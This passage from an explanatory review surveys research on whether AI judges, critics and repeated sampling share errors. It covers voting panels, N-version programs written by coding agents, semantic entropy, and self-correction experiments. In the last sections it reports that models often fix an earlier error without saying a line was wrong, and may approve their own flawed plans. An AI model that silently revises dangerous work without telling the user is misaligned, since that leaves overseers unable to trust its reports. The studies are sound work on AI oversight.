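When Kohli reworded the question, reversed the order of the labels or raised the temperature (which makes a model's choice of words more random), the panel's effective number of votes barely changed, staying between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. The average φ rose to 0.46, the effective number of votes fell to 1.94, and the majority's accuracy dropped to 69.2%. Kohli attributes this to shared reasoning amplifying shared errors.

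In each of these trials, all nine judges got the same new prompt, so the trials don't show whether different prompts for different judges would help. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, gave five small open models two prompt formats each, one asking which of two responses is better and one asking for ratings first. On RewardBench, a collection of response pairs with a known better member, two judges with different formats shared errors as much as two judges with the same format.

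### Stronger judges, and labels that may be wrong

Hossain and colleagues also tested much newer models on 400 of the RewardBench pairs. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three developers, were each right on 91% to 93% of the pairs. The average φ between them was 0.56, so the three judges amounted to 1.4 effective votes. The five small models, which were right 66% of the time with the same prompt format, had an average φ of 0.20. The φ between a strong judge and a small one was only 0.07.

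This looks like the same convergence with capability that appeared on the leaderboards, but wrong reference labels could produce much the same pattern. Suppose two strong judges independently err on 4% of items, and 4% of the reference labels are wrong. On a mislabelled item, both judges will usually be right, and both will be recorded as wrong. Each judge then has a recorded accuracy of 92%, and φ between them is 0.46 even though their true errors are independent. φ between one of them and a weak judge with a recorded accuracy of 66% would be about 0.10.

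These label error rates are invented and are not estimates for RewardBench. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels by flipping 1% to 10% of the labels at random, and φ barely changed. But they used the small models, which make so many errors of their own that a few wrong labels have little effect. When judges are more accurate, wrong labels may account for a larger share of their recorded errors. This is a reason for caution about all the findings that stronger models make more similar errors. Kim and colleagues have a related problem in a third dataset, where 20 models rated how well résumés fit job descriptions. The models' deviations from a human rating had a correlation of about 0.65, but anything odd about the human rating shows up in every model's deviation.

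Adding weak judges to strong ones raises the effective number of votes without necessarily improving the verdict. Even a judge that guessed at random would have errors uncorrelated with the others'. When Hossain and colleagues added the five small models to six strong ones, the effective number doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. The majority's accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%, but the three strongest judges alone reached 93.3%.

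Larger panels don't solve the problem either. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, ran 32 models on the sentence-pair task and two similar ones that Kohli had used, and the panel had between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes. Choosing the members more carefully helped a little. Li and colleagues took panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced one or two members with models that ranked fifteenth or lower. The right replacements made the panels' errors more varied and raised their accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. Finding these replacements requires a set of items with known answers.

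### What the comparison with people assumes

Kohli used the same formula to calculate that people had 5.8, 4.8 and 4.0 effective votes on the three tasks, compared with 2.2, 2.4 and 2.5 for the models. Kohli takes this as a sign that the lack of independence is specific to language models.

These figures come from ten artificial annotators, which Kohli created by drawing ten labels for each item from the hundred that people had given. An artificial annotator's labels are likely to come from a different person on every item, so it has no lasting habits. This is a reasonable approximation for strangers picked at random from the same pool. A team of reviewers with the same training and written guidelines might share habits that the sampling would miss, and their effective number could be much lower.

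Carelessness also raises the human figure. If annotators sometimes click the wrong button, those errors rarely coincide, so the panel looks more independent even though its members are less accurate. The models answered at temperature zero, which removes most of the comparable random error.

Li and colleagues show that the number of people a panel is worth depends on the measure used. At estimating what share of people would choose each label, their 32 models did as well as 2.3, 3.8 or 3.4 randomly chosen people, depending on the task. If the measure is instead how varied the deviations from human opinion are, the same panels are worth 4.2, 6.5 and 6.5 people. Kohli's comparison makes it plausible that people's errors overlap less than models' do, but the factor of about two shouldn't be taken literally.

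### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Programs avoid the problem of disputed labels, because a well-tested reference program shows what the output should be. In the classic 1986 experiment, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities write the same program without discussing it with each other. The program reads simulated radar reflections, checks fifteen conditions (mostly geometric), and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment.

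In a million further tests, 23 of the 27 versions gave the right output more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But two or more versions failed on the same input 1,255 times. If the versions had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Eight versions failed at once on two of the inputs.

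The shared faults occurred in versions from both universities, so a common teacher wasn't the cause. In one shared fault, students testing whether three points lie on a straight line checked whether the angle at one of the points was zero and forgot that 180 degrees also gives a straight line. Knight and Leveson found that about half of the faults involved two or more programs. They suggest that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone. They also suggest that compilers and tests may catch the individual faults and leave the common ones. If so, the faults left in a plan after its author has reviewed it may be the ones that other reviewers are also likely to miss.

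Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with AI coding agents in place of students. They asked five agent products, running 23 models between them, for programs in three languages, one from each of the 69 combinations. Of these programs, 48 passed the 200 tests. In the million-test run, 27 of the 48 never failed, but at least two failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. This comparison understates the overlap, because one very unreliable program, which failed on 10,469 inputs, accounts for roughly three quarters of the expected 115. Among the Rust programs, at least two failed together on 419 inputs, compared with an expected 5.

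Most of the shared failures come from one mistake. Two of the fifteen conditions ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many of the programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points (the circumcircle) and checked its radius. But if the points form a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle can contain them. For example, the circle through (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 around (5, 0) contains all three points. A program with this mistake would wrongly report that they don't fit inside a circle of radius 6.

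The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs by several agents. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, the two failed on exactly the same inputs in 34 of the 52 pairs from the same agent and 87 of the 158 pairs from different agents. However, none of the eleven accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed. Comparing a faulty program with any of these would have exposed the mistake, but comparing it with another faulty program would not.

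Ron and colleagues also simulated majority votes for every possible trio of the 48 programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio, and the worst case fell from 10,469 to 419. Much of the gain in the average comes from outvoting one very unreliable program, which contributes 218 of the 387 failures. Voting did far less to correct the common mistake. Eighteen programs failed on between 100 and 1,000 inputs. If these all share a fault, two or more of them will appear in 31% of random trios and outvote the third program whenever it is right. In the simulation, 32% of the trios failed on at least one input.

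### What voting gains across 224 problems

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) studied 224 programming-contest problems rather than a single problem, which could be unusual. Each of twelve models wrote five solutions to each problem for every combination of five programming languages and three kinds of prompt. The researchers discarded solutions that failed any of three basic tests and compared the rest on about thirty tests per problem.

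They then measured how much a majority vote improves on a single program, as a fraction of the improvement it would bring if the programs failed independently.

| | Three programs | Five programs |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same programming language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same kind of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
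| Different kinds of prompt | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. All twelve models gained more from voting with other models than from voting with more of their own samples. But the best pair, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, had a reliability of 0.97, while GPT-OSS alone had 0.98. Someone who knows which model is best may therefore do better using only that one.

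The choice of prompt had little effect. One prompt gave a plain instruction, another asked for step-by-step reasoning and a third asked for an unconventional or creative solution. Programs written with different prompts failed on the same tests about as often as programs written with the same prompt, and their code was only slightly less similar. Most groups in this comparison mixed several models, so it doesn't directly show whether one model does better with three different prompts than with the same prompt used three times.

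Nogueira and colleagues also report that failures overlap more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size. Their overlap score already shows strong overlap on ordinary tests (2.04, where zero means independence) and rises to 3.39 on edge cases. Most of this rise may be an artefact of the number of tests. For a given φ, the score grows with the square root of that number, and there were about twice as many edge-case tests as ordinary ones, which alone would raise 2.04 to about 3.0.

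Programs can also share a fault without failing on the same inputs. Nogueira and colleagues read about 650 faulty programs by hand. One problem was to work out which values on a grid are connected. The 34 faulty solutions to it failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same root cause. They relied on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, instead of the positions of the values. Many of these solutions would look fairly independent in a comparison of test results. The shared misunderstanding probably matters more for a critic, because a critic that also had it could approve all 34.

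### Why the studies disagree about families

The value of a cross-family critic depends on whether models from the same family share more errors than models from different families. Estimates of this difference vary widely, even in sign. The table gives the average φ for same-family pairs minus the average for other pairs. *UltraFeedback* is another collection of paired responses.

| Study | Task | Same-family pairs | Difference in φ |
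|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Sentence pairs | Two models from one developer | +0.05 |
| Kohli | RewardBench | Two models from one developer | +0.11 |
| Hossain and colleagues | RewardBench, strong models | Two Gemini models | −0.02 |
| Hossain and colleagues | RewardBench, small models | One model with two prompt formats | −0.08 |
| Hossain and colleagues | UltraFeedback, small models | One model with two prompt formats | +0.19 |

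*SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to validate labels for products in online shops. It also found a higher correlation within model families (average φ of 0.53) than across them (0.34).

Part of the disagreement comes from the small number of same-family pairs. Kohli's panel contains only two, one from OpenAI and one from Meta, and the strong models that Hossain and colleagues tested include only three pairs of Gemini models. Differences of a few hundredths based on so few pairs mean very little.

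"Family" also means different things across the studies. In Nogueira and colleagues' comparison, the closer programs come from the same model, and the effect is large and consistent. Some of the within-family pairs in *SynthAVE* apparently differ only in their prompt. In contrast, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini share a developer but not their weights. An agent product can be an even looser grouping. One of the five that Ron and colleagues used ran both Qwen and Gemma models, which come from different companies.

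Differences in ability can hide or imitate a family effect. If siblings differ a lot in strength, the weaker one makes many errors that the stronger one doesn't, so the pair looks fairly independent. Strong models from different companies can look very similar because they are close in ability. The three highest correlations in Kohli's panel are all between models from different families, and the highest is between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a φ of 0.60. When Kohli removed the weaker siblings and kept only the most accurate judge from each family, the panel became less independent, and its effective number of votes fell from 2.18 to 1.93.

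Ability may also explain why two studies seem to disagree about strong models. Nogueira and colleagues found that the stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, whereas Kim and colleagues found that accurate models made more similar mistakes. But most of the other models in the programming study were weak, and they shared crude faults that the strong ones avoided, such as methods too slow for large inputs. On one problem, four models wrote 209 of the 254 solutions that ran out of time. Both findings fit the idea that models' mistakes overlap most with those of models of similar ability, as they did on RewardBench.

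The type of task probably also matters. If most errors occur on items that are ambiguous or hard for every model, two model families will fail on the same items, and sharing a developer can add little to that overlap. If errors come from a particular model's habits, such as a faulty method it often uses, changing the model helps more.

For a user who currently has a model check itself, the programming results clearly favour using a different model over running the same one more times. Whether a model comes from a different developer is a much less reliable guide to which one to choose. In Nogueira and colleagues' tests, votes among five programs from GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash achieved 69% of the gain that would be possible if their errors were independent. With Ministral 3 and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, which also come from different developers, voting made the results worse.

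## Asking the same model many times: what agreement shows

Someone with only one model can still ask it the same question many times and see whether the answers agree. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) turned this into a three-step method.

1. Prompt the model to write out its reasoning before it answers.
2. Sample many responses to the same question. Sampling is partly random, so the reasoning differs from one response to the next.
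3. Ignore the reasoning and return the most common final answer.

The method assumes that correct reasoning tends to reach the same answer, while mistaken reasoning reaches different ones. This is plausible for arithmetic slips. If a model fails to carry a digit in one sample and misreads a number in another, the two totals will usually differ. With 40 samples per question, the method raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4% on school mathematics problems.

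In the database example, suppose six of twenty sampled plans switch off the old server before the test. A vote on that point corrects this mistake. But if the model learned in training that backup jobs copy every table, all twenty plans will rely on the backup. Because no two plans will be identical, a person also has to choose which points to compare, and is unlikely to choose the backup if every plan treats it the same way.

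### What a vote does to a right and a wrong favourite

Suppose a question has three possible answers. One model gives the right answer 45% of the time and each of the two wrong answers 27.5% of the time. Another model gives one particular wrong answer 60% of the time and the right answer 40% of the time. The table shows how often the most common answer is right, with ties broken at random.

| Samples | Model with scattered errors | Model with one repeated error |
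|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 40% |
| 3 | 49% | 35% |
| 9 | 60% | 27% |
| 25 | 76% | 15% |
| 101 | 97% | 2% |

The two models are about equally reliable when asked once, but voting makes one nearly always right and the other nearly always wrong, because with enough samples a vote returns the answer each model gives most often. The right answer wins if it gets more votes than any single wrong answer, even without a majority. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that even 30% of the votes can be enough if the errors are diverse.

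The size of the winning vote doesn't show which model is right. In a large sample, about 45% of the first model's answers agree on the right answer, while about 60% of the second model's agree on a wrong one. A user who trusts only answers with at least 55% support would reject the first and accept the second.

Most sets of questions contain both cases, so accuracy can rise and then fall as samples are added. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) reports this pattern from earlier work. Suppose a model has two possible answers to each question, and gives the right one 80% of the time on half the questions and 45% on the other half. Its accuracy is 62.5% with one sample, 68.0% with nine and 65.3% with 25, and it approaches 50% after that. This happens because the easy questions get almost all their improvement from the first few votes, while accuracy on the hard ones keeps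 falling.

In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) measured how often voting hurts on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Compared with a single answer, a vote among 64 lowered the chance of being right on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, which is possible because most of the losses are small. If a model gives the right answer 20% of the time, voting can lower its chance of being right by at most 20 points, but if the right answer is its most common one at 40%, voting can raise that chance by up to 60 points. Both models are small and do little better than guessing on this test, so voting probably hurts stronger models on fewer questions.

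### How far to trust a lopsided vote

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with fifty samples per question. The answers had been collected by 53 participants in a graduate course. On GPQA Diamond, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini reached that level of agreement in 62% of cases, and its majority answer was wrong in 36% of those. The larger model's samples agreed more often, but its majority answers were no more accurate overall.

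Newer models from another developer showed a similar pattern in a much smaller test of 48 questions, with ten samples per question. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those. Some of the errors may be faults in the answer key, since Ding found a few questions that looked ambiguous or mislabelled.

Some of the agreement was also unrelated to the content of the answers. When Ding shuffled the options, the accuracy of GPT-4.1-mini's majority answer fell from 50% to 29%, which suggests that the model often chose options by their position in the list, though with 48 questions the size of the drop is very uncertain. Shuffling the options between samples would turn some of these repeated errors into visible disagreement.

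Samples can agree on a wrong answer without influencing each other. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used some runs of a model to estimate which wrong answers it tends to give to each question. They then simulated independent votes with these tendencies and compared the level of agreement with that in other runs where the majority was wrong. For five open models, the simulation reproduced nearly all of the agreement. Eckhardt and Lee described this mechanism.

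Using Ding's data for GPT-4.1, the simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA Diamond and 59% to 78% on a mathematics competition. The course participants wrote their own prompts, and if the model's preferences shifted between runs, that would more than explain the rest.

### Semantic entropy

Counting votes is harder when answers are sentences, because "Paris" and "It's the French capital, Paris" are the same answer in different words. The standard measure of disagreement for such cases is *semantic entropy*. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample about ten answers to a question and put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. If p is the share of answers in a group, the entropy is

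H = −Σ p log p,

summed over the groups. It is zero when all the answers mean the same thing and grows as they spread over more meanings.

In an example from *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026), a very small model answered a multiple-choice question five times, with D, A, B, D and C. The answer shares are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, so the entropy is 1.92 bits. This was high enough for the system to pass the question to a larger model, which correctly answered B.

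Researchers usually score such detectors by *AUROC*, the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. In Farquhar and colleagues' tests, semantic entropy averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task, better than the alternatives they tried. They say it detects answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, but doesn't help when a model is systematically wrong.

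In the voting example, the model whose most common answer is right has an entropy of 1.54 bits, and the model with the repeated error has 0.97, so treating lower entropy as a sign of reliability favours the wrong model. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.58 on TruthfulQA, a collection of questions about common misconceptions.

Another option is to look at the probabilities the model assigns to the words it writes. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) notes that these could in principle expose an answer that is consistently wrong but given with low confidence. But in Bahuguna's measurements, even when a sample from Qwen2.5-7B disagreed with the majority, the model typically gave the letter it chose several hundred million times the probability of the next option. The model had already settled on an answer in its written reasoning,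 so the probability indicated only that the letter matched that reasoning.

### Errors that never vary

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) study wrong answers that a model repeats, which checking for disagreement can't reveal. They take the model's most likely answer to a question and randomly sample fifteen more. If the first answer is wrong and all sixteen mean the same thing, they call it a *self-consistent error*. Any other wrong first answer is an *inconsistent error*. This classification depends on the number of samples, since a model that gives a particular wrong answer 95% of the time will still give it in all fifteen samples in 46% of trials.

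Tan and colleagues counted both types in nine Qwen and Llama models, from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. A larger model is therefore right more often, but a larger share of its errors are ones that resampling can't expose. Larger models may still have learned fewer falsehoods than small ones. If their answers vary less in general, some errors that would be inconsistent in a smaller model will count as self-consistent in a larger one.

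They then tested several detectors on four models. Each test set contained right answers and only one type of error.

| Detector | AUROC, inconsistent errors | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe on the model's own internal states | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| The same, with a second model's states added | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

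Semantic entropy fails on self-consistent errors almost by definition. It measures disagreement between answers, and these errors have none, while some right answers have a little, so it can easily do worse than chance. The other detectors don't use disagreement, so it is more informative that they also did worse on these errors. When the model judged its own answer, it was less able to recognise errors it repeats than errors it makes only sometimes.

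A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activations whether an answer is right. The table gives results for probes trained on one set of questions and tested on the other. Tan and colleagues also had a second model read the question and the first model's answer, trained another probe on the second model's activations, and took a weighted average of the two probes' scores. The second model did not write a critique or its own answer.

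They expected this to work because self-consistent errors rarely coincided between models. Llama-3.1-70B consistently repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made such an error. But the Llama model is five times as large and could probably answer many of the questions correctly. The second model's size also mattered more than its origin. For answers by Qwen2.5-7B, the first model's own probe scored 0.825. Adding a small Qwen or Llama model raised this to 0.836 or 0.845, and adding a large one raised it to 0.869 or 0.879. With the large Qwen model, the best weighting gave no weight to the first model's probe.

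### Voting with reasoning models

In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) found that Qwen3's wrong answers matched more often when it wrote a long chain of thought before answering. The study compared the model's answers with its reasoning mode on and off, using the same weights, and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem were identical. Reasoning raised this rate from 30% to 49% for the 32-billion-parameter version on a mathematics benchmark, and from 65% to 77% for the 8-billion version on GPQA Diamond. The rate rose in all ten combinations of benchmark and model size.

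Reasoning also made the models right more often, so there were fewer problems where the pattern of errors could affect the vote. The share of problems on which fewer than half of eight samples were right fell from 37% to 14%. The two effects roughly cancelled. On the mathematics benchmark, voting closed about a quarter of the gap to perfect accuracy for both reasoning and non-reasoning models. Althoubi also tried giving more weight to more confident votes, but none of the 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark did significantly better than an ordinary vote.

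In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026), three open reasoning models answered 150 competition problems, and the majority of 16 samples was right 78.4% of the time. When the majority was wrong, the right answer appeared among the samples in only 43% of cases. Even a perfect critic could therefore correct fewer than half of the errors if it only chose between the sampled answers.

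Ma and Zhang then drew eight more responses from the same model and replaced the majority answer if enough of them agreed on a different one. This rarely changed anything. When the original vote was wrong, the new responses most often failed to agree on any answer. Many of these errors were therefore not wrong answers that the model gave consistently. A user could have noticed the disagreement, but more votes would not have produced the correct answer.

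Having the same model write eight programs to calculate the answer, and then running them, helped more. When at least six outputs had to match, the programs corrected 2.6 errors per 100 votes and introduced none. Writing a program and reasoning in prose may be different methods in Littlewood and Miller's sense. The improvement is based on a small number of questions, and Ma and Zhang did not test whether running the code caused it.

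### Agreement between producing and judging

A model can also agree with itself across two roles, by approving what it has produced. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, call this *generator-evaluator self-consistency*. It differs from voting, which is also called self-consistency. They asked each model to produce something with a particular property, then asked the same model whether its output had that property. In one test, the model edits a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, then answers the edited question. In others, it writes an example of a concept or a deliberately flawed explanation, and later judges what it wrote.

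The tests covered 491 concepts and ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Scores were adjusted so that 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. They varied widely, and newer models weren't always more consistent. On the task of giving a right answer for a wrong reason, GPT-4o scored 1.00 and GPT-5 scored −0.05.

Mancoridis and Hitzig then compared consistency with a set of clinical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. For each model and medical concept, they measured how often the model reproduced these mistakes, controlling for its accuracy on medical exam questions. More consistent models made more of the mistakes. They estimate that a model scoring 0.2 higher on consistency has about 25% higher odds of reproducing a mistake (p = 0.036).

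Mancoridis and Hitzig found no clear sign that shared false beliefs, the obvious explanation, are the main cause. A model that is wrong about when a symptom needs urgent care will give bad advice and then approve it, which counts as consistency. If such beliefs were the main cause, each model should make the most mistakes on the concepts where it is most consistent. But within the same model, the association between consistency and mistakes across concepts almost disappeared (p = 0.66), although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect.

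The result therefore depends on differences between ten models, which could have many causes, including a general tendency to say yes. A model that approves everything will often appear consistent in these tests, and Mancoridis and Hitzig say they have not fully separated this tendency from consistent use of concepts. Much of the association also comes from a single test, which measures whether a model accepts its own right answer when the reasoning behind it is incomplete. A model that accepts incomplete reasoning may also leave safety warnings out of its medical advice, which was a common mistake in the clinical set.

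## Experiments that change only who seems to have written the text

A model may approve its own mistake because it lacks the knowledge to catch it, or because it has that knowledge but doesn't apply it to its own output. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, calls the second case an *activation failure*. In the database example, a model that lacks the knowledge that a backup job can skip tables will miss the problem with the refunds in anyone's plan. It is an activation failure if the model would object to a colleague switching off the old server before the test but approves the same step in its own plan. The difference matters when choosing a critic, because presenting the plan differently might fix an activation failure without a change of model, while missing knowledge has to come from outside the model.

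Researchers can separate the two causes by keeping a text the same and changing only who appears to have written it. This is easy with chat models, which receive a conversation as one long text with markers separating the user's turns from the model's. An experimenter can often put any words in either one's turns.

### One error, two apparent authors

Tsui gave models questions together with a wrong answer or a faulty piece of reasoning. With an *external* error, the fault is in the user's message and the model replies to it. With an *internal* error, the same words stand at the start of the model's own turn, and the model carries on from there. Tsui counted how often the model still reached the right final answer, and measured the gap between the two conditions as

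gap = 1 − (accuracy after an internal error) / (accuracy after an external error).

A model that recovers from 80% of external errors and 20% of internal ones has a gap of 75%. If it recovers from both equally often, the gap is zero.

The test had three parts: 286 trivial questions (such as which letter comes after A), 1,313 school mathematics problems with errors that GPT-4.1 had inserted, and 448 harder problems with real mistakes from model-written solutions. The table gives the average accuracy of 14 open models, none using a reasoning mode. The middle column gives their accuracy when Tsui added the word "Wait" after an internal error.

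| Questions | Internal error | Internal error, then "Wait" | External error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 50% | 96% | 91% |
| School mathematics | 18% | 80% | 88% |
| Harder mathematics | 20% | 50% | 62% |

The gap averaged 64.5%. It was smaller but still large in two closed models, at 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most closed models don't let outsiders write the start of the model's turn, so this test can't be run on them.

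Because the gap is a ratio, it can be large even when moving the error helps little. On the harder problems, Llama-3.1-8B recovered from 18.1% of external errors and 2.0% of internal ones, a gap of 89%. But moving the error to the user's turn raised recovery by only 16 percentage points, and about 82% of answers were wrong either way. For the 14 models together, activation failure was the larger problem. If we weight the three parts equally, and assume that a model that recovers from an internal error would also recover from the same external one, the models recovered from 29% of errors in both conditions, from another 51% only when the error was external, and from 20% in neither.

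But the two conditions differ in more than the apparent author. A user who sends a question with a wrong answer attached is more or less asking for comment, and the model has a new turn to reply in. After an internal error, the answer may already look finished, and the model can stop. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the author's role from the position in the conversation. Also, no one asks the model to check its work, as a user would when asking for a critique of a plan.

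### Why "Wait" helps

Adding "Wait" shrank the average gap by 89.3%, to about 7%. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. The models could therefore already correct most of these errors when one added word prompted them to. Every item in the test contains an error, though, so the result doesn't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer.

Tsui's explanation is that the data used to turn models into assistants rarely shows anyone correcting themselves. People who write example answers for training submit polished ones. In five common collections of such data, the median example contains none of the words that usually signal a correction ("Wait", "Hold on", "However" and a few others). In two collections of text written by reasoning models, the medians are 30 and 170 such words. Reasoning texts are much longer, which explains some of the difference but hardly all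 of it.

To test the explanation, Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning texts that include corrections, and the gap shrank by 76.0%. On school mathematics, accuracy after an internal error rose from 1.9% to 36.3%, while accuracy after an external error fell from 65.2% to 55.6%. The fall also narrowed the gap, but most of the narrowing came from the improvement on internal errors. Over 98% of the training texts were unrelated to mathematics, so the model probably learned a general habit of correcting itself rather than more mathematics. Models that DeepSeek had trained on 600,000 reasoning texts showed a similar reduction, and reasoning models in general had a small or negative gap.

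Tsui also looked for the cause inside two small models. A model represents each word it reads as a long list of numbers, called *activations*. Tsui recorded the activations at the last word of the error in both conditions, subtracted the external values from the internal ones, and averaged the differences over many examples. This average, the *conversational-role direction*, describes how the model's internal state differs when the error is in its own turn. Subtracting a multiple of this direction while the model processes an internal error pushes the model's state towards what it would be if the user had written the error.

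This made the models correct themselves more often. At the strongest setting, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy after internal errors in school mathematics rose from 1.9% to 31.4%, and Qwen2.5-7B's from 19.0% to 60.8%. Pushing equally hard in a random direction left them at 2.8% and 19.2%. The direction from school mathematics also worked on the harder problems, though less well. So the role of the text has a causal effect on whether these two models correct it. But "Wait" also makes them correct themselves more often, even though it hardly moves the activations along this direction. Tsui concludes that at least two nearly separate mechanisms can set off a correction.

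### Errors the models really made

All of these results come from errors that someone placed in the model's turn. Tsui chose this design because a model's natural errors mix missing knowledge with activation failure. But a same-model critic has to catch natural errors.

Tsui therefore also tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, each on mistakes it had made and left uncorrected in mathematics and factual questions. When Tsui moved these mistakes to the user's turn, the models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and question set.

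Qwen2.5-7B's results differ greatly between the two kinds of test. With the error in the user's turn, it recovered from 89.5% of the inserted errors in school mathematics and 57.6% of the real mistakes in the harder problems, but from only 6.4% of its own mistakes in a third set. The third set includes olympiad problems, but the figure is still only 12.5% without the hardest ones, so difficulty explains only part of the drop. Selection probably explains much of the rest, because the model has already failed once at any problem where it made a natural error, but might otherwise solve a problem with an inserted one.

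Tsui treats the 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower limit on how many of the models' own errors are activation failures. Even this limit may be slightly too high, because a model that reads its old mistake in a new turn also gets a second attempt at the problem, and some second attempts succeed by luck. Ruling this out would require comparing the result with a second attempt where the model doesn't see the mistake.

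The other 90% or so can't all be attributed to missing knowledge either. Tsui's score requires the right final answer, so a model that says a step is wrong but fails to find the right one gets no credit, although that would be a success for a critic. The model may also know something that neither presentation brings out. For example, it might answer correctly if asked about the faulty step alone. This experiment can't separate these cases from missing knowledge.

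Changing the apparent author got these small models to correct at most about one natural error in nine. Larger models may do better, but the check didn't include any. The 64.5% shows that activation failure exists and can be severe. It doesn't estimate how many of its own errors a model would catch in a fresh context, and Tsui warns against reading it as a measure of how often models fail in use.

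### Getting a model to name the error

A critic has to point out faults, and a model can reach the right final answer without doing so. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) directly measured whether models point out a fault. They inserted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's own reasoning. They then asked every model to audit its reasoning and identify anything wrong, which removes one of the problems with Tsui's design. In one condition, the model got only this request. In the others, it also got an exact copy of the claim, presented as a user's message, a calculator's output or an entry in the system's memory.

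Llama-3.3-70B flagged none of 30 wrong claims in its own reasoning, but flagged 26 of them when the copy appeared as a memory entry. For Claude Sonnet 4, the count rose from 16 to 28. The most effective way of presenting the copy raised the rate significantly in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, by 23 to 93 percentage points.

The copy might help only because it shows the model where to look, so Chen, Su and colleagues tried other ways of repeating the claim to Qwen2.5-72B. A second copy inside the model's own reasoning raised the share of claims it flagged by only 6.7 percentage points. Setting the copy apart with brackets or neutral tags raised the share from 16.7% to between 33% and 40%, and presenting the copy as a memory entry raised it to 70.0%. Showing the model where to look therefore does help, but more than half of the gain came from the apparent source. When warned that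 its earlier thoughts might contain errors, the model flagged 3.3% of the claims, fewer than without the warning.

Final answers hardly improved in any condition. The models often worked out the right result without mentioning that an earlier line was wrong. Chen, Su and colleagues conclude that the models can check the claim but don't treat a line of their own reasoning as something they can reject. If this holds for plans, a model asked to review its own work might produce a better version without telling the user that the first one was dangerous.

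It is less clear how to use the method, because someone has to know which claim is wrong before copying it into another role, and by then the critic has little left to find. One could copy every step of a plan in turn, but the main tests contain only wrong claims, so they don't show how many good steps the model would reject. The experimenters also supplied those wrong claims, and Tsui's check on natural errors suggests that the gains would be much smaller for mistakes that reflect what the model believes.

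### Rating code in the conversation that produced it

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, come closer to ordinary use, because their models judged work they had just done. The models wrote patches for real software problems and rated how likely each patch was to be correct. The software's own tests then showed which patches worked. Khullar and colleagues compared three arrangements:

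- At baseline, the model rates the patch in a new conversation, where the patch is part of the user's message.
- In the same turn, the model writes the patch and rates it in a single response.
- In the next turn, the user asks for a rating after the model has finished the patch.

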